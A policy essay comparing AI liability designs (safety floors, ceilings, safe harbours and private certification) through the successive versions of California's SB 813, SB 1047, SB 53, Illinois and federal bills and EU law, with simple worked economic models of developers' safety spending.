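# Floors, Ceilings and Safe Harbours in AI Safety Regulation: How Legal Protection and Private Oversight Change Developers' Effort

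## What floors, ceilings and safe harbours are

A government that wants safer artificial intelligence can set a legal minimum for safety and leave developers liable for the harm they cause, or it can promise legal protection to developers who meet a standard. California's legislature has considered both designs. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards. SB 813 offered a defence against injury suits to developers whose products a private body had certified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee compared the two bills in its April 2025 analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). It wrote that SB 1047 would have created a floor, though many had thought the floor too high, while SB 813 was "outsourcing the critical role of government oversight and setting a ceiling".

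The committee argued that once a developer holds the certificate, it has little economic reason to look for new risks or to do more than the certificate requires. This is the complaint behind the word "ceiling", and it may be true. But people in this debate use the word for three different things: a legal limit on a developer's exposure to lawsuits, a federal limit on what states may require, and the level of safety spending above which each developer has no private reason to go. Only the third is a fact about how developers behave. Telling the three apart requires some liability law.

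### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It is the general rule in California, whose Civil Code holds everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care or skill. Strict liability makes whoever causes the harm pay for it, however careful they were. It is unsettled which of the two should govern AI. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), left the choice to courts, agencies and legislatures.

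Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, even if its model did great damage, so liability already ends at some level of effort. A safe harbour differs in who sets that level and when. It states the conditions for protection in advance, whereas in a negligence case a judge or jury decides after the harm, knowing what went wrong, and the developer has to guess beforehand how much care will count as enough.

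The legal scholar Susan Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, describes a safe harbour as a rule that particular facts comply with the law and bring no penalty, without settling whether anything else complies. One of Morse's examples, in the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), is E-Verify, a system for checking that a new employee may work in the United States. Someone outside that safe harbour has broken no law and can prove the right to work in another way, perhaps with a green card. Morse warns that people outside a safe harbour may still be treated as lawbreakers, especially where intermediaries apply the rule. An AI developer without a voluntary certificate could meet the same suspicion from customers or insurers.

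A floor works from the other end. It marks out conduct that certainly breaks the law and promises nothing to those who stay above it. Morse's name for a rule of that shape is a "sure shipwreck", and a commentary from Dalhousie University, *convergence versus bunching* (2015), picks out as Morse's central claim that the two kinds of rule create different incentives. (The phrase "safe harbour" also names something else in AI policy, the legal and technical protection that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, want for outside researchers who test companies' models.)

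### A ceiling on exposure and a ceiling on effort

Suppose a developer called Larch is about to release a model. A serious accident would cost Larch $200 million in lost customers and repairs, and cause $300 million of damage to other people. Safety work makes the accident less likely, as the table shows. For simplicity, assume Larch must pay for any harm it causes to others unless it holds a certificate. The certificate requires $10 million of safety spending and removes all $300 million of liability.

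| Safety spending | Chance of accident | Larch's expected cost if liable | Larch's expected cost if protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 20% | $110m | $50m |
| $20m | 10% | $70m | $40m |
| $30m | 6% | $60m | $42m |
| $40m | 5% | $65m | $50m |

Each cost is the safety spending plus the chance of an accident multiplied by the losses that fall on Larch. Larch does best to spend $30 million if it is liable and $20 million if it has the certificate. So the ceiling on exposure is $10 million and the ceiling on effort is $20 million, because Larch still wants to keep its customers. The critics are right about the direction of the effect here, since protection reduced safety spending by $10 million, but spending did not fall to what the certificate requires.

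If an accident cost Larch itself only $50 million instead of $200 million, its cheapest course under protection would be to spend $10 million and stop, and the two ceilings would coincide. A more demanding certificate could raise Larch's spending above the level that liability alone would induce. If Larch's own loss were again $200 million and the certificate required $40 million of spending, Larch would still want the certificate, because its expected cost would be $50 million with it and $60 million without it.

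How precisely a standard is written also matters. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that specific rules give developers certainty but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but leave developers less sure of what they require. If a safe harbour has a checklist, Larch knows exactly where it may stop. If the safe harbour instead requires "reasonable" compliance, Larch has some reason to do more, because it cannot be sure it is protected until a court has ruled.

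### A ceiling on the states

The remaining sense of "ceiling" comes from constitutional law, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, distinguishes express preemption, where the words of a statute displace state law, from implied preemption, which courts infer from a statute's structure and purpose. Courts may infer it when federal regulation fills the whole field, when complying with both state and federal law is impossible, or when state law obstructs the aims of federal law.

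Floor preemption bars states from going below a federal standard but lets them adopt stricter standards of their own. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which does this for pollution standards. Ceiling preemption bars states from demanding more than the federal standard. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe a law Vermont passed in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed legislation that barred state labelling rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress usually sets some federal standard when it preempts state law, so the strictness of that standard matters as much as the bar on the states.

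Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, used "ceiling" in this sense in June 2026. He complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a draft House bill would turn the existing floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. He was objecting to a limit on state lawmakers, which can exist without any limit on lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act, which the draft's two lead sponsors introduced that July, is an example. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would preserve generally applicable laws. Ordinary negligence law is one such law.

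The two limits can still overlap. Adkins and colleagues cite the Supreme Court's 2000 decision in *Geier v. American Honda*, which held that federal car-safety regulation displaced injury claims under state common law (law that judges develop case by case), even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. An undated analysis from the Senate Commerce Committee raised a similar worry about a proposed bar on state AI regulation, arguing that "regulating" includes common-law and product-liability claims. Some proposals openly seek both limits. The White House framework of March 2026, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), would shield developers from lawsuits and preempt state laws on their liability.

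A compliance savings clause is a standard tool for legislators who want to limit the states without limiting lawsuits. Under such a clause, a company that has obeyed the federal statute can still face claims under state law (Duke University, 2022). This keeps a federal minimum from also serving as a safe harbour.

### From immunity to evidence

Legal protection varies in strength, and the history of SB 813 covers most of the range. The strongest form, full immunity, blocks a claim altogether.

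An affirmative defence defeats a claim if the defendant proves a particular fact. How much it protects depends on the fact. In the version of SB 813 that the committee analysed, the defendant had to prove that its product was certified at the time of the injury. It would then win however careless it had been, unless its misconduct was intentional, and the committee regarded this as close to full immunity. Some state cybersecurity laws require a fact that is harder to prove. *Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies* (2021), a law firm's newsletter, describes a defence for companies that create, maintain and reasonably comply with a written security programme, which followed a similar law in Ohio. A Utah company that wrote a programme but did not follow it should lose the defence. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) describes milder state laws that let the claim go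 ahead but limit the damages or protect the company in class actions.

A rebuttable presumption is weaker still: the court starts from a conclusion that evidence can overturn. SB 813's author agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. Someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so such a presumption may change little at trial. The legal scholar Emily Cauble treats both safe harbours and presumptions as hybrids of a fixed rule and an open standard, and a hybrid can be very close to either.

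The weakest form of protection treats compliance only as evidence of care. The version of SB 813 that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm. It also creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard, which partly addresses Morse's worry about those left outside. The Consumer Attorneys of California had told the committee in 2025 that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with good standards, so the signed law seems to leave liability in California roughly unchanged. Within about eighteen months, the bill went from offering near-immunity to treating compliance as evidence, so an argument about "SB 813" is hard to interpret without knowing which version it refers to.

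### Three kinds of outsourcing

The committee objected to outsourcing oversight to private bodies as well as to a ceiling. These bodies set standards for developers, audit them or certify them under public authority. SB 813 first called them multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) and later independent verification organizations (IVOs). Governments can give them quite different jobs.

The most limited job for a private overseer is checking whether a developer has followed rules that public authorities made. The annual compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act is mostly this kind of check. A large developer writes its own safety framework, but the framework has to meet minimum requirements that a Commerce Department official sets.

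A private body can also decide what the rules should be. For the very largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would add an IVO to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is so broad that the IVO would decide most of what the test requires. The 2025 version of SB 813 went further. Each MRO would have written its own plan and standards, and the state's Attorney General could have approved or rejected the plan but not modified it.

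Finally, a private body's certificate can change who pays for harm, as it did in the 2025 version of SB 813. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such effect, so the bill would outsource oversight without putting a ceiling on developers' exposure. Utah's cybersecurity law does the reverse. A company can claim protection from suits by proving in court that its own programme qualifies, without a private certifier.

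A safe harbour can weaken an audit requirement. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers an Illinois law under which AI companies pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by demanding little, until only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit deters a company from hiring one that would approve anything. If the auditor's certificate also blocked the lawsuit, that deterrent would disappear. In comments to NTIA, the policy group The Future Society called seeking an outside audit to escape liability "liability-washing".

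Supporters of SB 813 answered that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could set strong standards and keep them current while remaining accountable to government. The committee also called independent expert evaluation a strong policy aim, but it disagreed with supporters about rewarding certified developers with legal protection. It suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough to make developers seek certification. Whether developers would accept demanding private oversight for that trust alone is an empirical question.

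### What each kind of evidence can show

Statutes and bills settle what protection a developer would get and on what conditions. They are no guide to how it would respond.

Economic models work out how developers respond from assumptions, as the Larch example does with four rows of invented numbers. A good model shows the conditions under which protection lowers or raises effort, and can refute a claim that protection must do one or the other. It cannot show whether those conditions hold for AI companies.

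Experiments come closest to isolating a cause. If researchers assign auditors or inspections at random and behaviour then differs between the groups, the assignment is very likely the reason. But the subjects so far have been factories or students in a laboratory, rather than companies training frontier models, and the harms were ones researchers could count before the study ended.

Natural experiments compare firms or places affected by a change in the law with similar ones that were not. They involve real companies with real money at risk, though other things may have changed at the same time. The choice of outcome also matters. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, examined the many US laws that reduce a company's liability if it has "effective" internal compliance structures, and found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct. A study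 that counts new compliance programmes after a safe harbour is introduced may therefore be counting programmes that do little to prevent misconduct.

Histories of delegated oversight follow a regime over decades, long enough to show whether standards slipped or improved, and how. But they cannot show what would have happened under a different design. Writers also tend to choose disasters, so a collection of cases will overstate how often private oversight fails.

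The only evidence from the AI industry itself is how developers behave, and there is little of it because the companies are few and the laws are new. California's transparency act for frontier developers took effect only in January 2026. When a company does more than the law requires, its conduct alone cannot show whether it fears lawsuits, wants customers' trust or hopes to prevent stricter rules, and those motives would lead it to respond differently to a safe harbour.

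## What the AI bills and laws provide

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a scheme for certifying AI that drew on a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. The versions published by CalMatters show that by January 2026, eight months before it became law, the bill no longer contained its strong legal protection.

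### SB 813 as first written

Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies, the MROs, to certify AI models and applications. Each applicant had to submit a plan explaining how it would audit developers before and after release, how it would address dangers such as biological weapons and models escaping their developer's control, how long its certificates would last, and what it would do when a certified developer stopped complying. The Attorney General had to consider the applicant's staff, methods and independence from the AI industry. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill set no threshold for independence and that each MRO would audit its own independence. A designation lasted three years, but the Attorney General could revoke it sooner if, for example, the MRO systematically ignored its plan or a product it had certified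 caused significant harm.

The certificate gave a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defence attached to the product, so both the developer of a certified diagnostic tool and a hospital that bought it could have relied on it.

In return, developers had to exercise "heightened care" and follow best practices. The bill did not define heightened care, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained about that and about other vague terms, such as "acceptable mitigation of risk". The MRO's own plan would have settled what heightened care meant. If it meant more than the ordinary care that negligence law already requires, developers would have had to do extra safety work to get protection, as Larch does when its certificate requires $40 million of spending. If an MRO let it mean less, developers would have got protection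 with little extra work.

### The committee's argument

The Judiciary Committee reasoned that liability compensates people injured by others' carelessness and makes companies careful because they may have to pay. It thought that a near-complete defence would remove both the compensation and the incentive, and it examined the consequences for developers, for the companies that deploy their products, and for the MROs.

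A developer that fears a negligence suit has a reason to test its product well and keep monitoring it after release. The committee's complaint about a ceiling follows from this, since a certificate would remove that reason. The loss would matter more for AI than for most products, because no certification process can anticipate every danger of a system that works in open-ended settings and keeps changing.

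The bill was a little better than that argument suggests, because a developer had to keep its certificate, not just earn it once. The defence applied only if the product was certified at the time of the injury, and an MRO had to decertify products that no longer met its requirements. A developer that wanted to stay protected would have had to keep meeting those requirements, so a vigilant MRO could have kept raising the level of effort at which developers stopped. The weak point was the delay before a product lost its certificate. A coalition of opponents, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down an airliner. The developer would keep its defence even if the MRO had already begun to decertify the drone, and even if the Attorney General had already moved against the MRO.

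The committee gave an example of how the bill would affect claims against deployers. A developer obtains a certificate for self-driving software and sells the software to a company with a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family can recover nothing from the company or the developer. The bill's only sanction is that the MRO may lose its designation. The committee saw a similar gap for chatbots. If a certified companion chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the family would lose its claim, although SB 243, another bill then before the committee, provided for such a claim.

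The committee also thought that deployers would avoid examining certified products for danger, so that nobody could later show that they had caused harm intentionally. This is hard to reconcile with the car example, where the company knows about the problems and is still protected, so it has no reason to stay ignorant. Both can hold only if deployers are unsure how a court would treat them. A cautious lawyer might well advise a fleet operator not to compile crash reports, because they could start to look like evidence of intent. The incentive to avoid knowledge is therefore plausible, but it arises because the exception for intentional misconduct is unclear in borderline cases. A legislature could fix this by withholding protection from anyone who knew, or should have known, of a serious defect.

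The committee added that MROs would compete for developers' business, and that the easiest way to win it would be to ask less of them. The Attorney General would learn what an MRO was doing mainly from the MRO's own audit and annual report. However, Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill and hoped to become an MRO, estimated that only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify. Competition would therefore be limited, though a developer could still shop around. An MRO also stood to lose its designation, and with it its whole business, if a product it had certified caused significant harm. That threat would deter leniency where accidents are frequent, but it would be a poor deterrent for catastrophes, because an MRO could approve careless developers for years before anything went badly wrong.

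### What the supporters answered

The legislative findings in the 2025 versions, as reproduced by CalMatters, state that legal protection is an effective way to encourage responsible development. They predict that lower litigation risk would increase both investment and care, and that certification would become a competitive advantage, "incentivizing a race to the top for transparency and safety". The findings do not explain why care would increase, but a demanding voluntary scheme could have that effect. California had no mandatory safety standard for frontier models at the time, so the realistic alternative to certification was negligence law alone. If legal protection drew developers into the scheme, they could end up doing more than they would have done outside it.

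McNerney's office described much the same bargain when it announced the bill. It said that the standards would be voluntary and public, and that developers who met them would be eligible for certain legal protections. At the committee's hearing on April 29, 2025, however, McNerney gave a different reason for developers to take part. According to CalMatters' transcript, he said the plan was that certification would "open up the marketplace to them". The committee had suggested the same thing as an argument for dropping the defence, because if buyers insist on a certificate, developers will get one even without legal protection.

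The academics who supported the bill were more concerned with speed and expertise. Their letter, published as Fathom's *Open Letter*, called the scheme a novel and promising way to let AI drive innovation while reducing the risk of harm to people and property. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. They argued that AI moves too fast for traditional agencies, which is a good reason to let independent experts write the standards. It would be just as good a reason if meeting those standards gave developers no legal defence, which is roughly where the bill ended up.

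The Senate floor analysis of January 2026 quotes Fathom's argument that private verifiers can adjust to changes in technology in ways that static rules cannot. Fathom pointed to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the LEED certificate for green buildings. Securities regulators require listed companies to use the accounting rules, while developers of buildings mostly seek LEED certificates because tenants and buyers value them. Neither the accounting rules nor LEED depends on immunity from injury suits.

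### The presumption of May 2025

McNerney agreed to the committee's amendments, and the committee passed the bill by ten votes to none. The new text replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. It also required the Attorney General to set minimum requirements for MROs' plans and rules on their conflicts of interest.

The presumption applied only to suits against developers, so in the committee's example the family could have sued the fleet operator, a deployer, in the ordinary way. Once the presumption was limited to developers, most of the argument about deployers who prefer not to know no longer applied. This change attracted less comment than the move from a defence to a presumption.

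Speakers at the hearing disagreed about how much the presumption would help developers. Under the bill, a plaintiff could overcome it by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The committee's chair, Senator Thomas Umberg, considered this a low bar. He said that once the plaintiff offers evidence that the model fell below the standard of care, "basically you're off to the races". According to CalMatters' transcript, Leora Gershenzon had argued earlier, in testimony against the bill, that even a presumption makes cases harder to prove, and that "there is a business interest for companies to actually do less" as a result. The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff wrote in a fiscal note, repeated in the Senate floor analysis, that the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they would otherwise have dropped.

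Gershenzon is right about the direction of the effect, but its size could easily be zero. Larch does best to spend $30 million on safety when it is liable for all $300 million of the damage an accident does to others. It would prefer to spend $20 million only if its liability fell below $50 million. At $50 million, spending $20 million on safety has an expected total cost of 20 + 10% × (200 + 50) = $45 million, and spending $30 million has the same expected total, 30 + 6% × (200 + 50). So a legal rule would have to remove more than five sixths of Larch's liability before Larch dropped to the next level of spending in the table. A full defence removes that much, but a presumption that can be rebutted by one solid piece of evidence almost certainly does not. If Larch could choose amounts between those in the table, it would spend slightly less in response to a small reduction in liability,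 and to that extent Gershenzon's objection is correct.

Senator Akilah Weber Pierson raised a problem that certificates would have whether they created a defence or a presumption. She said hospitals had adopted AI tools that seemed unbiased and only later discovered from their own patient data that the tools were biased, and she asked how long a certificate would last. McNerney answered that it would depend on how the technology evolved, and a supporting witness said that the standards should include monitoring and incident reports after release. Weber Pierson did not vote. Her worry is that standards an MRO applies honestly and carefully could prove wrong two years later. A court applying negligence law with hindsight would have less of this difficulty.

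### From certification to auditing

The bill then stalled, and was still in committee on May 23, 2025, according to its history on Plural Policy. In October Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a refined version would return in 2026 with a different type of legal protection, and that similar bills would appear in other states. By the following summer Ohio had a proposal for independent verification organizations, and Connecticut had a pilot programme.

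The version of the bill that returned in January 2026 gave developers no legal protection from lawsuits. A new state commission would designate the private verifiers, now called IVOs, and each IVO would still write its own plan. The plan had to define an acceptable level of risk, choose measurements for it and set targets, and the commission could not modify it. This version therefore delegated as much as the original had. In the Senate floor analysis, the trade association TechNet objected that the scheme now lacked clear incentives, which would fit with the legal protection having been the main attraction. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

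In June 2026 McNerney rewrote the bill again, returning the job of writing standards to a public body. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would publish two tiers of standards. A minimum compliance standard would test whether a system met the requirements of California law. An advanced safety standard would test whether it substantially exceeded them, reflected emerging best practice and achieved demonstrable results. IVOs would be the auditors qualified to apply the advanced standard. Failing to meet either standard would not by itself make a company liable. A July amendment added the clause that treats an audit as evidence.

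The two tiers were the bill's most direct answer to the complaint about ceilings. With a single certificate, customers learn only that a developer has passed, so the developer gains no reputation from doing more. A second, higher certificate would let it gain reputation from further effort. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, said the advanced tier would give developers who exceed the minimum "a credible way to show it". The advanced tier would still have had its own ceiling, and it would have worked only on developers whose customers cared.

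TechNet objected that a California definition of "substantially exceeds" would add to a patchwork of state rules. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could judge standards for everything from health care to transport, and asked whether the standards were meant as advice or as regulation in disguise.

### The law as signed

The text that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, which GovBuddy reproduces, includes neither the tiers nor the commission. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. An audit under the law assesses the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. IVOs must show expertise in assessing AI risks more broadly, but the state will not publish a standard for exceeding the legal minimum. No company has to hire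 an IVO or undergo an audit.

The law's only provisions on liability are a clause that makes an audit relevant evidence and a rule that missing a standard does not by itself create liability. They create no defence or presumption and do not change the plaintiff's burden of proof. A developer can show the jury its audit, and presumably so can the plaintiff, because the clause refers to an audit having taken place and does not require a favourable result. A developer that commissions a thorough audit and then ignores the findings may therefore be worse off in court than one that did not commission one.

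The clause covers audits that follow a standard identified under the law, but it is less clear which standards those are. The June version assigned a commission to write them. Under the signed law, the agency mostly sets criteria for auditors, considers existing standards in doing so, and convenes working groups to help identify standards. Until it has done that work, the clause may not cover any audits.

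The law has stricter rules on auditors' independence than the first version did. A company may pay its IVO at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result, and the company may not control the IVO. The agency can consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to remove an IVO. The ban on contingent fees does not stop an auditor from being lenient in the hope of repeat business. But a developer now gains much less from leniency than it would have in March 2025, when the certificate would have ended most injury suits. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

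The Senate had approved the final text by 37 votes to none, and McNerney's office presented it as proof that California would lead in assessing AI's risks because Washington would not. The law governs who may call themselves a qualified auditor. It contains no safe harbour, so it cannot be used to test the claim that safe harbours become ceilings.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, the bill that the Judiciary Committee presented as a floor, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. A state board would have overseen the rules, and the Attorney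 General could have sued to enforce them. A savings clause would have preserved duties and remedies under other laws.

SB 1047 and SB 813 both provided for private auditors but differed in the legal effect of compliance. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have treated the quality of its safety protocol, and how faithfully the developer had followed it, as relevant but not conclusive. The difference has since narrowed, because the signed SB 813 gives audits nearly the same status.

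In his veto message, which the Judiciary Committee quotes, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, not that it left developers liable. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether a floor with full liability is politically possible.

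SB 53, the transparency law that Newsom signed in 2025, is a more modest floor. A developer that trains frontier models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Developers must publish information about new frontier models when they release them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 gives developers no defence against injury suits.

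California's SB 53 does not set a standard for how safe a model has to be. The developer writes its own framework and must then follow it. Because the Attorney General can enforce each promise, a company could respond by promising little, even without a safe harbour. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 53*, records the view of critics on the other side that even this much regulation was premature, because the evidence was still too limited to justify it and early safeguards could stifle innovation.

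An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required an annual outside audit of whether developers followed their own protocols, but the legislature removed that requirement. By July 2026, audit requirements had also been removed from bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots, and California had not enacted any. Business groups opposing AB 1405 argued that the AI auditing profession hardly existed, with no common procedures and no system for disciplining bad auditors. The Assembly committee concluded that this gap was the main obstacle, more than any lack of interest in auditing. The final version of SB 813 is an attempt to fill the gap.

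### Two designs in Illinois

Illinois considered a safe harbour and an audit requirement in the same year. SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had published and followed a safety protocol. The bill had no private overseer to judge the protocol, so developers would largely have set their own standard for earning the protection.

This makes SB 3444, which did not become law, a clearer example of what the Judiciary Committee feared than SB 813 was. Under SB 813, an MRO might have demanded more than a developer wanted to do, but a developer that writes its own protocol can include only what it already planned and then has a legal reason to do no more. The shield would also have covered the worst accidents, where the harm to others is largest relative to the developer's own losses. Larch, too, spent only the minimum under protection once its own loss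 was small compared with the harm to others.

SB 315, from July 2026, applies to developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It largely follows SB 53 in requiring each developer to publish a framework, updated each year, that covers catastrophic risks, security, governance and the company's internal use of its models. It adds the annual outside audit that California had dropped. According to the Assembly committee, the auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also disclose its conflicts of interest in the report, and the lead auditor must sign it. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, and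 the developer must publish a summary.

The committee's account of SB 315 includes no defence, presumption or immunity for a developer whose audit is clean. That makes the bill a floor in the sense used here, and ordinary negligence law appears to still apply. The audit may increase a careless developer's exposure to liability, since a plaintiff could use a signed report of material deviations as evidence.

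The audit checks only whether a company followed its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework was good enough, so a developer that promises little and does it can pass every year. The remaining threat of a negligence suit restrains that developer, because a jury may decide that the framework itself was careless.

### The Great American AI Act and other federal proposals

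In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Twice a year, a large frontier developer would have to hire an IVO, a private overseer, to verify that it was complying with the act and to assess whether its safety framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. Developers would have to give the IVO access to their unredacted records and staff.

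The draft gives the government far more control over IVOs than SB 813 did in 2025. As the Assembly committee describes it, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and receive the results of their audits. The Center could refer cases to the Attorney General for enforcement and suspend or revoke an IVO's licence. Developers would still choose and pay their IVOs, but an IVO that was lenient with its clients would have to hide this from the regulator that receives its audit results.

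In exchange for this oversight, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The Assembly committee lists no liability shield among its provisions, so the draft could affect injury suits only through that bar, though the effect could be large. If someone sues a developer for training a model carelessly and wins, state law has in a sense regulated how the model was developed, and the Supreme Court's decision in the Honda case shows that federal law can displace such claims without naming them. A clear savings clause would remove the doubt about whether these suits survive. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced the following month, would remove most of it by preserving generally applicable laws. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026.

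Other federal proposals would protect developers more openly. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give developers immunity from suits over errors their products make when used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, provided the developer publishes and updates documentation of how the model works and where it fails. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. In November 2026 the White House asked for lighter regulatory liability for incidents that developers report, to encourage disclosure. That request concerns developers' exposure to regulators, not their liability to people they injure.

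### The European Union

European law combines a safe harbour against regulators with strict liability towards people injured by defective products. Under the AI Act, a system that follows harmonised standards, which private standards bodies draft at the European Commission's request, is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. Liability for injuries falls under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they were careful. A court will presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, but compliance creates no presumption of safety. A manufacturer is not liable if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement or, in most cases, if nobody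 could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Following a harmonised standard therefore limits a developer's regulatory risk in Europe but leaves most of its liability in place, so the developer still has a private reason to do more than the standard requires.

### The texts compared

| Text | Duty on developers | Overseer | Protection from liability | Exceptions and limits |
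|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Take reasonable care against critical harms; follow a safety protocol; annual audit | State board, Attorney General and outside auditors | None | Other legal duties and remedies remain |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Voluntary: heightened care and best practices | Private MROs designated by the Attorney General | Affirmative defence for anyone sued over a certified product | Intentional misconduct; product must hold a certificate when the injury occurs |
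| SB 813, May 2025 | Voluntary, as before | MROs, with state rules on plans and conflicts of interest | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, for developers only | Contrary evidence overcomes it |
| SB 813, January 2026 | Voluntary certification | IVOs that write their own plans, under a state commission | None | – |
| SB 813, June 2026 | Voluntary minimum and advanced standards | Commission writes standards; auditors and IVOs apply them | No liability solely for missing a standard | July amendment: audit is relevant evidence, not conclusive |
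| SB 813, signed September 2026 | None; audits are voluntary | IVOs designated by a state agency | No liability solely for missing a standard; audit is relevant evidence | Audit does not decide the case |
| SB 53 (California, in force 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | State authorities | None | Heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, not enacted) | Publish and follow a safety protocol to qualify | No private overseer | Shield from liability for critical harms | Lost if the developer does not publish and follow its protocol |
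| SB 315 (Illinois, signed July 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual audit | Outside auditors; state agencies can read reports | None listed in the Assembly committee's account | Applies above $500 million in revenue |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft, June 2026) | Comply with the act; verification twice a year | IVOs under federal licence | None listed in the Assembly committee's account; three-year bar on state laws about model development | Effect on injury suits depends on how far the bar reaches |
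| RISE Act (federal bill, 2025) | Publish and update model documentation to qualify | No private overseer | Immunity for errors when professionals use the product | Recklessness and wilful misconduct |
| EU AI Act and Product Liability Directive | Meet the AI Act's requirements | Public authorities; private bodies draft standards and assess some systems | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act only | Strict liability for defects, with limited defences |

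## Economic models of safety effort under floors and safe harbours

SB 813, SB 53 and the other texts would leave developers paying for different shares of the harm they cause, and a standard economic model shows how much the share matters. A developer spends x on safety, and the harm it can expect to cause other people, H(x), falls as x rises. The developer pays for a share λ of that harm, so it chooses the x that minimizes its own total cost, x + λH(x). The best x for society minimizes x + H(x), which counts all of the harm. The developer chooses this x when λ is 1 and spends too little when λ is lower.

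### One developer choosing how much to spend

Suppose a developer that spends x on safety causes expected harm of H(x) = 100/(1+x), with both amounts in millions of dollars, and expects to pay for a share λ of that harm. With no spending, expected harm is $100 million, and each extra million reduces it by less than the one before. The developer stops when one more dollar of spending would reduce its expected payments by exactly a dollar, which is when 100λ/(1+x)² = 1, or x = 10√λ − 1. Under full liability (λ = 1), it spends $9 million and expected harm falls to $10 million, for a total of $19 million, the lowest possible cost to society.

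Few developers can expect to pay for everything. If injured people win compensation 60% of the time, and the developer can afford 60% of what it then owes, λ is 0.36. The developer spends 5, and its own cost is 5 + 0.36 × 100/6 = 11. Society's cost rises to 21.7. (This version of liability ignores fault, so the developer pays its share however careful it was.)

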